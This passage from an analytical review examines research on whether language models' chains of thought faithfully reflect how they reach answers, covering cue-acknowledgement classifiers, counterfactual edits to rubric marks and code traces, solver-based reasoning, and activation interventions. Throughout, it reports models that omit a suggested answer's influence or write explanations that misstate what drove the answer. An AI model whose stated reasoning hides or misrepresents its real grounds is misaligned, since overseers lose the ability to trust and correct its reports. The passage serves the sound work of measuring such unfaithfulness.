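| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the second classifier and seventh under Claude. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both, so the largest differences between models hold under both classifiers, but the ranking of the middle models doesn't mean much.

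Most of the disagreement comes from cues that involve social pressure. When the cue was somebody's opinion, the second classifier and Claude agreed on 56.5% of 2,034 chains. Because the second classifier accepts almost everything, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

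Only the second classifier found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Claude found one in 2 cases. For cues about how a grading program worked, kappa was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Young gives an example that the pattern matcher and Claude classify differently. A chain of thought includes the professor's suggestion of B, followed by the claim that a careful analysis also leads to B. The pattern matcher counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

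Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's reading seems better to me for judging what produced the answer. The model gave a different answer when there was no professor, so "I also arrive at B" is probably misleading about the role of the suggestion. For judging whether a human reader would notice that a professor was involved, a mention is enough. There are no human judgements of these chains to compare the classifiers with, so evaluators should say which question they are using the classifier to answer and preferably report results from two classifiers.

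The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. Many reasoning models produce a long thinking section and then a separate answer for the user. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking sections but only 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but they may also be leaving things out because the answer is shorter. Either way, a teacher who reads only the final explanation will miss any acknowledgement left in the thinking section.

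These differences make it hard to compare studies. For DeepSeek-R1, Yanda Chen and colleagues report 39%, while Young reports 74.8% or 94.8%. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the classifiers don't explain the whole gap.

### Is leaving the label out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting the cue doesn't prove an explanation is unfaithful. A network performs too many operations across its layers for a short text to describe them all, so an explanation that leaves out the cue may be incomplete and still describe part of what produced the answer. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

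That seems logically right. Their experiments are meant to show something stronger, that many chains without an acknowledgement are faithful in another sense. Some of the experiments are more convincing than others.

One experiment replaced the whole chain with three dots to test whether the chain affected the answer, and found that only some chains did. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor's opinion as the cue, the answer changed on 531 of 1,181 science questions whose chains hadn't acknowledged the cue, but on none of 83 questions from StrategyQA. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B with the metadata cue, it changed on 1 of 471 questions from a third dataset.

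Another experiment trained the model to "unlearn" one step of its reasoning chain at a time, then asked it to answer without writing a chain. The chain counted as faithful if unlearning any single step changed the answer. Llama-3.2-3B's chains passed on 54 of 83 usable science questions. The test is lenient because a longer chain has more chances to pass. For Gemma, the researchers chose settings that let unlearning change up to 5% of answers to unrelated questions. At that rate, an eight-step chain would pass by accident about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34).

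They also sampled 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would acknowledge the cue. If c of the n chains that switch to the cued answer acknowledge it, the estimate for one question is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B got close to 0.9 at k = 16, and the other small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black squares, more samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which a larger budget can fix.

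I don't think this follows. More samples don't give any single chain more room, so the experiment doesn't test whether chains omit the cue for lack of space. We would also expect the rise if a model acknowledged the cue occasionally and at random. With a 13% chance per chain, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 tries is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random acknowledgement should produce similar growth for every kind of cue, apart from differences in the starting rate. But the starting rates differ greatly. At Gemma's 0.4% for the metadata cue, 16 tries give only about 7%, which would look almost flat on a graph. (Both calculations assume the same chance on every question.) The rate for a single chain is also the relevant one, because a teacher normally reads one explanation.

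Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a cue has through the chain from the effect it has directly. Let x be the question and c the chain the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the cue and c_h the chain the model writes for that. If p is the probability of the cued answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

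As an invented example, suppose p is 0.10 for the original question and chain. Adding the cue but keeping the old chain raises p to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Using the new chain without the cue raises p from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. The new chain never mentions the cue, but it still moves the model towards the cued answer when the cue is absent.

With the professor's opinion as the cue, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. With the metadata cue, the direct effect was usually larger, and the indirect effect for Qwen-3-32B was negative, meaning its chains pushed slightly away from the cued answer. These results show that a chain that doesn't acknowledge the cue is not always an after-the-fact explanation with no effect on the answer.

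But a chain can affect the answer and still mislead its reader. Some of the examples Zaman and Srivastava print contain false statements that favour the cued option, and in one the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear of obstacles. Such a chain may well have led the model to its answer. But the reader can't tell from it that the model would have argued for a different option if the professor had suggested one, and someone checking whether a model used a supplied label needs to know this.

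The measurements also have a weakness. Zaman and Srivastava used a small language model to judge whether chains acknowledged the cue, and it agreed with their own reading on 80 of 100 chains. The error rates they report imply that only 16 of the 100 acknowledged it, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on 84. The model found 5 of the 16 and wrongly flagged 9 others. To check that missed acknowledgements didn't explain their results, they repeated the first two experiments using only chains without any of the cue's words, and found much the same pattern.

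Other evidence makes lack of space a less likely explanation for many omissions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a thought into models' reasoning, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", and measured how often they disclosed it. Repeating a four-word reason takes almost no space. Yet when the thought was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and the much larger Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. With more plausible thoughts, DeepSeek-R1's rate reached 35.3%. The models hadn't produced these thoughts themselves, however, and might behave differently with their own reasons.

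Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without relying on omissions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes cases in which a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. At least one of those arguments can't be sound. The paper reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

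A wrong label allows a similar check on an explanation. Suppose we change our student's second mark from false to true, which raises the implied score from 5 to 7, and the grader answers 7. It might explain that the rubric credits the second item, which is accurate. It might list the marks without mentioning where they came from, which leaves us with the dispute about omissions. Or it might write that the student explained the second item well, which the evaluator can confirm is false by reading the exam. The grader could have misread the student, so the evaluator should also look at its explanation from the run without labels. If the grader said in that run that the second item was missing, an ordinary misreading is much less likely.

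## Testing written reasoning when the label fixes the answer

Free-form explanations are hard to check because someone has to judge what they mean, and judges disagree. A filled-in rubric avoids this problem if a fixed rule turns its marks into a score. When an evaluator changes a mark, the rule determines the new score, and a program can check whether the grader gave that score.

This makes it possible to test whether the model uses marks that it wrote itself. The model fills in the rubric and scores the exam. The evaluator then changes one of the marks and asks the model for a new score. If the model bases its score on the written marks, the new score should match the edited rubric.

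### Choosing an edit

Our student's marks are (true, false, true, false), which are worth 3 + 2 = 5 points. Flipping the last mark to true adds 1 point, so a grader that works from the marks should now answer 6, while one that scores the student's text directly should still answer 5.

Swapping the second and third marks isn't a useful test, because the total stays at 5. Of the 15 other ways to fill in this rubric, 13 imply a different score and would work as tests.

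The evaluator can also use the rule to work out what the new answer should be, which a weaker kind of test doesn't specify. For example, *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) counts a reasoning step as faithful if altering it changes the final answer in any way. By that standard, a grader that answers 2 after we flip the last mark would pass, even though the edited marks imply 6. A grader would also fail if it kept its score at 5 after the swap, which is the score the marks imply.

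Free-form reasoning often has no rule that could supply a better target. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sets conditions for editing it. An edit may make a claim false, but it must change only that claim and must not give away the expected answer. The evaluator discards any edit whose implied answer is unclear. With rubric marks, it is easy to change one mark alone and to tell which answer the edit implies.

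### When there are only two possible answers

A model can match an edited label by luck, especially if the answer is just "supported" or "refuted". A model that picks a verdict at random every time agrees with its own checklist half the time, with the edited checklist half the time, and with both a quarter of the time. Guessing alone therefore produces a drop from 50% to 25%, which could be mistaken for a model following its checklist until someone edits it. With nine equally likely scores, guessing would match one rubric 11% of the time and both about 1%.

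A model that always repeats its first verdict does worse than the guesser, because repeating a verdict that matched the checklist is wrong whenever an edit reverses that verdict. A following rate well below 50% can therefore be evidence that a model ignores edits, provided its answers are readable.

Edits that leave the implied verdict unchanged, such as the swap, can serve as a control. The evaluator can measure the percentage of verdicts that change after edits that reverse the implied verdict, then subtract the percentage that change after the control edits. The result is 100 − 0 = 100 points for a perfect follower, 50 − 50 = 0 for the guesser, and 0 − 0 = 0 for the model that repeats itself.

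### Twelve models and four kinds of label

Somov and colleagues ran the editing test on 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They used four datasets.

| Dataset | Input | Label the model writes | Answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | 6 to 8 rubric marks | A score | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | A claim, with questions and explanations | 1 to 7 yes/no answers | Supported or refuted | 178 |
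| TabFact | A statement and a table | A query over the table | True or false | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | A short Python function and its input | The variables' values, line by line | The function's output | 788 |

In the paper's RiceChem prompt, each true mark is worth one point, so the model only has to count true marks instead of adding up different point values.

The test has three steps.

1. The model writes a label and an answer.
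2. If the label is correct, the researchers make a counterfactual edit, which changes the label so that it implies a different answer. If the label is wrong, they make a correction, which replaces it with the correct label.
3. The model receives the original prompt again, followed by the edited label as the beginning of its own response. It adds only the final answer.

In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a score of 7. When the researchers made a counterfactual edit, changing one of those marks to false, the model answered 6.

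A CRUXEval example uses a function that adds 1 to its input and then doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers changed the trace to y = 7, which implies a single answer, 14, because the code stays the same. The model still needs the doubling step from the code to get 14, so the label doesn't make the model's input redundant the way rubric marks do.

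For item i, let m̂ᵢ be the model's own label and ŷᵢ its answer. Let m*ᵢ be the edited label and ŷ*ᵢ the answer the model gives after seeing it. The bracket 1[...] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The three measures are

F_ID = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = C(m̂ᵢ)]

F_OOD = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷ*ᵢ = C(m*ᵢ)]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = C(m̂ᵢ) and ŷ*ᵢ = C(m*ᵢ)]

F_ID is self-consistency, the share of answers that match the model's own label. F_OOD is post-edit consistency, the share that match the edited label. F_Strong is strong faithfulness, which requires both on the same item, so it can't be higher than either of the others. (ID and OOD stand for "in distribution" and "out of distribution", because the model wrote the first label itself but might never have written the second.)

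None of these measures requires the label or the answer to be correct. In another RiceChem example, Qwen3-8B marked four checklist items true but gave a score of 6. The correct checklist had two items marked true, and after the correction the model answered 2. This example fails F_ID, passes F_OOD and fails F_Strong. Somov and colleagues say the model's original checklist supports the 6, but the checklist they print supports only a 4.

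### How much of the gap is ordinary error?

These are the averages over all 12 models, calculated from the individual results.

| Dataset | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | F_ID − F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Somov and colleagues report a gap, shown in the last column, of about 18 to 23 percentage points on every dataset except TabFact. That range appears to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. They conclude that the written labels influence the answers but don't reliably determine them.

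The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that always uses the rubric but sometimes miscounts also produces one. Suppose the model counts correctly 83% of the time, and its errors before and after the edit are independent. It would get both scores right on 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of exams, which leaves a gap of 14 points even though it never ignored an edit.

Qwen3-235B's actual RiceChem results were almost exactly this, with F_ID and F_OOD both at 0.83 and F_Strong at 0.70. Comparing F_ID with F_OOD is therefore more informative than the gap. The largest models matched the edited rubrics about as often as their own on RiceChem, but not on CRUXEval.

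| Qwen 3 model | RiceChem F_ID | RiceChem F_OOD | RiceChem F_Strong | CRUXEval F_ID | CRUXEval F_OOD | CRUXEval F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 8B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 32B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 235B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

For Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval, consistency was 0.74 before the edit and 0.16 when it had to hold both before and after it. If errors had been independent and stayed at the original rate, the second figure would have been about 0.55.

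The results probably differ because the models have no other good way to arrive at an exact RiceChem score. Without written marks, they got only 27% of the scores right on average. With a short Python function, a model can work out the output from the code and ignore the trace. A model that is better at reading code can do this more often, which would explain why the largest Qwen model followed edited traces least.

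That explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't include CRUXEval accuracy without a trace, so we don't know how well each model can run the code itself. It would also help to know how often the models gave the function's true output after an edit. If Qwen3-235B usually answered 8 in examples like the one above, it was probably running the code itself. If it answered 9 or 13, it was making some other error.

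The idea that more capable models depend less on their written reasoning predates this paper. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) compared models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight tasks, writing out reasoning changed the smaller model's answer more often than the larger model's.

### Why queries raised accuracy on TabFact without controlling the answers

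On TabFact, average accuracy was 41% without a query and 49% when the model wrote one first, while F_Strong was only 0.22. Writing a query may improve accuracy despite the low F_Strong by directing the model's attention to the right rows and columns. The model can then judge the statement from the table without working out what the query would return.

The results suggest this happened often. Answers matched the models' own queries on only 29% of items, so at least 49 − 29 = 20% of items had a correct answer that the query didn't imply. Some of those queries may have been impossible to run. The edited queries were made from correct ones, which may be why F_OOD was higher than F_ID. But an F_OOD of 0.48 is about what guessing between two possible answers would give.

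The improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The 41% excludes Qwen3-235B, which had no test without a query, while the 49% includes it. On the 11 models with both results, accuracy rose from 41% to 47%, with seven models improving and four getting worse. Qwen3-32B rose from 28% to 73%, but 28% on true/false questions is so far below guessing that many of its answers were probably unreadable, and the prompt with the query may have produced a more readable format.

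### Corrections and counterfactual edits

Somov and colleagues found that most models followed counterfactual edits more reliably than corrections. They take this to mean that it is easier to disrupt a right answer than to repair a wrong one.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two kinds of edit apply to different items. Corrections happen only when the model's own label was wrong, and those items are likely to be harder. The edits can also differ in size. In the two RiceChem examples, the counterfactual edit changed one mark and the correction changed two. A fairer comparison would start with the same set of wrongly labelled items, replace some labels with the correct one and others with a different wrong one, and change the same number of marks each time.

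A successful correction is also weaker evidence that the model used the label. After a correction, the label and the input support the same answer, so a model that reads only the student's text may get the expected score. The model may even have given the right score before the correction, if the rubric had two errors that cancelled out. The paper requires counterfactual edits to change the implied answer but doesn't mention the same requirement for corrections.

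F_OOD combines counterfactual edits and corrections in proportions that depend on the model. The more often a model writes correct labels, the larger its share of counterfactual edits. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of edit would make the models easier to compare.

### Failing to apply the rule, or failing to use the label

A grader that answers 5 when the edited marks imply 6 may have ignored the edit or added the marks incorrectly. Somov and colleagues tried to rule out addition errors by giving eight of the models a tool that applies the answer rule. The model passes its marks to the tool, and the tool's result counts as the model's answer. The test is then whether the model passes the edited marks to the tool.

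With the tool, the gap between F_ID and F_Strong fell below 3 points in most cases. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem: Gemma-2 2B, with a gap of 26 points, and Falcon-3 3B, with 18. The paper concludes that most of the original gap came from difficulty applying the rule. For CRUXEval, however, it says that the tool blocked a shortcut, confirming that the larger models had been bypassing the trace.

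With a tool, the model only has to copy text from a few lines earlier. This is easy both for a model that adds badly and for one that would have ignored the marks when choosing a score. So the experiment shows that the model and tool together usually follow an edit, but it doesn't show why the model alone failed to.

On AVeriTeC, the model may also fail because it has to infer from worked examples how the checklist answers determine the verdict. The printed instructions ask for a verdict "based on the filled checklist" but don't explain the rule, which the tool already contains.

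To separate these causes, an evaluator could give the model the rule and the edited marks without the student's answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model calculates 95 of 100 scores correctly this way, but only 60 when the prompt also includes the student's answer. Difficulty with addition explains about 5 of the 40 failures. The other 35 appear only when the prompt includes the student's answer, so they probably come from relying on it, though the longer prompt could also cause some errors. For CRUXEval, the evaluator could delete the code that has already run and ask the model to continue from y = 7.

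The wrong answers are informative too. After an edit that changes the implied score from 5 to 6, an answer of 5 suggests the model ignored the edit, while an answer of 4 suggests it miscounted. A true/false task can't distinguish these errors, because the only readable wrong answer is the old one.

Making answers follow the label more closely can also make them less accurate. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49 to 28% on TabFact, from 59 to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40 to 30% on CRUXEval, and rose by only one point on RiceChem. When a model has to use its own query and the query is poor, it can no longer reach the right answer another way. A school might still accept some loss of accuracy so that teachers can correct the grades, but it should measure the loss first.

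### Telling or training the model to follow the marks

The standard prompt doesn't mention that someone might edit the label. Somov and colleagues also tried two stronger versions. The first says that an outside intervention may have altered the label and that the model should trust the label over the original input. The second calls the label "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and tells the model to follow it even when it contradicts common sense.

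The paper describes the gains as limited, based mainly on two models with 8 billion parameters. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. The full results on AVeriTeC are better for some larger models, with F_Strong rising from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. Qwen3-32B's F_ID hardly changed, so its gain came from following edits. It could already apply the rule reasonably well and seems to have needed an instruction about which source to trust.

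The same prompt made almost no difference to Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval, where its F_Strong stayed near 0.15, but on AVeriTeC the model's accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Bad judgement is a hard way to explain zero accuracy when there are only two possible verdicts, so the researchers' program probably couldn't find a verdict in the output. All three measures count an unreadable answer as unfaithful, so the share of unreadable answers should appear beside them.

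The researchers also fine-tuned two models with direct preference optimisation. In each training pair, the preferred response followed the edited label and the rejected one kept the original answer. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy | F_ID | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
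| TabFact | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |

Most of the 21-point gain in F_Strong on RiceChem seems to come from better counting rather than from learning to follow edits. F_ID rose by 23 points, and dividing F_Strong by F_ID gives the share of self-consistent items on which the model also followed the edit. That share rose only from 83% (0.52 / 0.63) before training to 85% (0.73 / 0.86) after.

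On AVeriTeC, the same share fell from 43% to 31%. The model became much more accurate and more consistent with its own checklists, but in the cases where it had been consistent, it followed edits to the checklist less often. A developer who looked only at accuracy and self-consistency would have missed this drop.

### Is it a mistake to ignore a false mark?

Ignoring a counterfactual edit does not make a model's answer wrong. The function in the CRUXEval example returns 8, and the trace with y = 7 is false, so a model that answers 8 is correct. Likewise, a grader that keeps our student's score at 5 after a false edit has given the score the student deserves.

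A score that doesn't change after an edit is still a problem for a teacher who expects it to change, and for anyone who uses the rubric to understand the score, since marks that add up to 6 don't explain a 5. Whether the model has also failed to follow instructions depends on the prompt. Under the standard RiceChem prompt, the model must fill in the rubric strictly from the student's answer, so a false mark already conflicts with the prompt. The stronger prompts give the edited label priority, so a model that ignores it is clearly failing to follow instructions.

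The output format makes it impossible to tell whether the model detected and rejected the false mark or never attended to the marks. The edited response ends with "Final grade", and the model can add only a number, which is 5 in both cases.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's thinking section and let the model continue. If the model later departed from that reasoning, they counted it as consistent only if it identified what was wrong with it.

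The full measure of faithfulness also requires the inserted reasoning to change either the model's own reasoning or its answer, compared with a run without the insertion. As the formula is written, a model that openly rejects the flaw and returns to its original conclusion passes the consistency check but fails this requirement, so the measure doesn't count every justified rejection as faithful.

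### What the causal framing requires

Somov and colleagues describe their setup using the front-door criterion from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It lets researchers estimate the effect of X on Y from observations alone, even if something unmeasured influences both. One condition is that X affects Y only through an intermediate variable.

That condition fails if the model can get from the exam to the score without using the written marks. The model receives both the exam and the marks, and the CRUXEval scores, which were high before editing and low afterwards, suggest that it does use such a direct route. Applying the front-door criterion would assume that the direct route doesn't exist, even though the test is supposed to detect it. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, avoids this assumption by treating the answer as a function of both the query and the reasoning.

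The editing results don't depend on the front-door criterion, because the researchers set the label themselves and kept the input fixed, so they could observe the effect directly. But that effect may vary with the input. A grader might follow an edited mark when the student's handwriting is unclear and ignore it when the answer is easy to judge, and an average over all exams would hide this. Editing might also change how the model works, so its behaviour afterwards isn't certain evidence of what it did before.

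### With reasoning mode on

Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning mode, so their results don't directly apply to models that think at length before answering. Such a model may fill in the rubric several times in its thinking section and then copy it into the final response. If an evaluator edits only the final copy, the model can still use the original marks in the thinking section.

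Editing a single step in the thinking section may not be enough either. According to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), reasoning chains are redundant, so a model can often recover the correct answer from other steps after someone alters an important one. An unchanged score may only mean that the model recovered the original mark from the unedited steps.

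Another option is to change a step, delete everything after it and let the model continue, as *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) did on ten questions. The paper scores each step by how often corrupting it makes a successful chain fail. The average was 0.41 for the original steps and 0.88 after the researchers removed the less important ones. This again suggests a lot of redundancy, although the sample is very small.

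With a known answer rule, the evaluator can make better use of what the model writes after the edit. Suppose we change the last mark in the model's thinking from false to true, so that the implied score is 6, and let it continue. It might

- keep the edited mark and answer 6, as we would expect if it uses the marks
- change the mark back to false, explain why, and answer 5
- leave the mark as true and still answer 5.

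The first two scores match the final version of the marks, and only the last contradicts the rubric beside it. Comparing every answer with the evaluator's edit would group the last two cases together, even though the model was open about its change in only one of them.

Han and colleagues' results suggest that turning on reasoning mode doesn't solve the problem. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on 7,186 items and found 49.7% of outputs unfaithful. Most of the failures were inconsistencies between the reasoning, the explanation and the answer, and they were most common in mathematics and code. The 49.7% figure can't be compared with the gaps Somov and colleagues found because the two studies used different tests and definitions. Han and colleagues relied on a language model to identify the position each passage supports, a step that a rubric with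 a fixed rule makes unnecessary.

Corrupting a model's written reasoning can even make its answers more accurate. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose answers to arithmetic problems depended on its reasoning, and a Gemma model that became more accurate on logic problems when its reasoning was corrupted. The two examples differ in both model and task, so they don't show which matters more.

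Outside researchers can't easily run these tests on closed models because, as Han and colleagues explain, such models often have protections against editing their reasoning. When the team put flawed reasoning in an ordinary message instead, models often treated it as something the user had said. The best evidence about edits to a model's own reasoning therefore comes from open-weight models.

### Letting a solver compute the answer

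Giving the last step to a separate solver is a more direct way to make the written label determine the answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a question into a program, and a conventional solver runs the program to get the answer.

To answer a question about 3 cars in a car park and 2 more arriving, the model writes code that stores the two numbers and adds them. A Python interpreter runs the code and returns 5. If someone changes the 2 to a 4 in the code and runs it again, the interpreter returns 7. The model can't keep the old answer, because the interpreter produces the answer.

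Lyu and colleagues motivate this with an ordinary chain of thought about a boy who starts with 13 Lego sets and sells some to pay for video games. It calculates that he must have had $200 in total, then gives 0 as the number of sets left without any step that leads to 0, which a solver can't do.

With Codex, an older OpenAI model, the method outperformed ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. Its guarantee holds even when the model writes the wrong program, because that program still produced the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, says its reasoning is faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct. Solving the original problem correctly does require a correct formulation, but even an incorrect one accurately shows what the solver did.

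The guarantee covers only the step from program to answer. Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim the translation step is interpretable. One of their examples asks whether an apple would sink in water. The model writes that an apple has a density of 0.75 and water a density of 1, and the solver compares the numbers and answers no. The model may have recalled the density of an apple, or it may have remembered that apples float and picked a number below 1, and the program and answer would be the same either way.

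In grading, a calculator guarantees that the score follows from the marks, but the model can still pick a score of 5 directly from the answer and then produce marks that add up to 5.

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models scheduling, logic and planning problems and told them to write a program to solve each problem instead of solving it themselves. In 85% of 2,000 runs, the model did some of the solving in its reasoning anyway. In 77%, this part of the reasoning contained a complete answer before the model had written the program.

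Most programs then solved the problem from scratch. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) used the answer from the reasoning in some way. Of these, 47 just printed that answer, 88 hard-coded some of the model's earlier decisions, and 28 ran a search that was steered towards the earlier answer.

When the answer in the reasoning was correct, every program that printed it passed the usual test of its output. When that answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that computed an answer independently. But 37 of those 84 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning, so the model may have misunderstood the problem in the same way both times, even when it wrote a program that computed the answer.

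The most effective remedy was to hide the details from the model, since it can't work out a meeting time from intervals it hasn't seen. On two of the datasets, the researchers replaced names, times and places with placeholders, and the program received the real values only when it ran. Solving in the reasoning, measured in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), fell by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points (95% interval −0.5 to 5.9). Warnings in the prompt were much less effective.

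A grader has to see the student's answer, so this method doesn't transfer completely. But an evaluator could hide the rubric's point values and let a calculator apply them. The model could still mark an impressive answer generously on every item, but it couldn't choose marks to reach exactly 5 without knowing each item's value. Nobody in these studies has tried this on rubrics. A simple first test would have the model mark the same exams with and without the point values, then compare both sets of marks with the teaching assistants' marks.

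## When editing the reasoning changes how the model works

Editing a grader's marks may make it stop relying on them, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that it normally ignores them. Suppose a teaching assistant fills in a rubric and normally adds up the marks without rereading the exam. If someone changes one mark to something plainly wrong, the assistant may notice the mismatch, reread the exam and give the original score. The marks still determine the score on every exam whose marks nobody has edited.

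### Two copies of the same number

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it add two three-digit numbers, a task it might or might not need written steps for. They then put 256 additions into one fixed format based on how the model usually writes.

For 111 + 435, the chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5 and adds them one at a time: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, and 541 + 5 = 546. The sum then appears twice, once after the words "So the sum is" and once in a note about what to output.

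At each of five steps, they replaced a number with the matching number from a run on a different addition (an interchange intervention) and recorded the number the model produced next. For example, if the second 511 becomes 611, a model that works from the text should write 641 instead of 541.

On average, the model wrote the predicted number 39.3% of the time. Two of the five steps just state the sum, which requires only copying, yet at the first of these the model followed the edit only about half the time and otherwise gave the original sum.

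Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had determined its answer independently of the chain. That conclusion is too strong, because the edited chain still contains 541 + 5, and the model can compute 546 from that.

A table in their appendix shows how much such leftovers matter. For the step that produces 541, the researchers changed one or both of the 511s before it.

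| Number changed | How often the model wrote the predicted sum |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the researchers changed both copies of 511 to 611, the model used 611 every time, even though the text then claimed that 111 + 400 = 611. Changing only the second copy would have wrongly suggested that the model mostly ignores this step. The answer shown to the user changed 99.2% of the time when they edited the last two statements of the sum, but never when they edited only the last one.

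When the two copies disagreed, the model often seems to have used neither. Kang and colleagues suggest that it instead calculated the intermediate sum from the two original numbers.

These percentages count only the model's top choice. The model gives every possible next number a probability, and the original and predicted numbers often both had substantial probabilities in the same run. So the model rarely uses or ignores a step completely, and an edit may just change how much the model relies on each of two sources.

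### Correct it, follow it, or work around it

In the next experiment, the researchers edited the chain and let the model write the rest. They did this at 12 positions in each of the 256 additions, which gave 3,072 continuations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them, and two people also labelled 60.

| What the model did | Example | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: pointed out the error and fixed it | "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
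| Follow-through: carried the error through to a wrong answer | 252 + 175 comes out as 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: added an odd step that made the error harmless | 252 + 175 becomes 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: reasoned with the error, then gave the correct answer anyway | The steps for 148 + 753 lead to 601, but the stated sum is 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues treat correction and follow-through as signs of real reasoning, and recovery and override as signs that the model already had an answer and was making the text fit it. The override example is hard to explain any other way, since nothing in the edited steps leads to 901.

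The researchers acknowledge that corrections are harder to interpret. The model might write "Wait" because it checked 112 + 100, or because it had already worked out an answer and the chain was heading towards a different one.

The rates are also rough. The 60 hand-labelled chains came from only five additions, and the researchers adjusted Claude's instructions until its labels matched theirs on 57 of those 60. The match is therefore weak evidence of Claude's accuracy on the other chains.

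Still, the categories distinguish rejecting the edit from ignoring it. In 58 of the 60 chains, the final answer was the original one. A test that checks only the final answer would count all 58 as ignoring the edit, although the model openly rejected it in 44 of them.

### Preventing the model from reacting to the edit

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit changes how the model gets its answer. Both experiments concern the step that turns 511 + 30 into 541.

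A transformer updates each token's activations layer by layer, so editing the text changes the activations from the first layer on. The researchers instead replaced the number's activations at a single layer with those from the same place in a run on a different addition problem. At layers 5 to 19, the model mostly wrote the sum that the replacement implied. At earlier and later layers, it mostly wrote the original sum.

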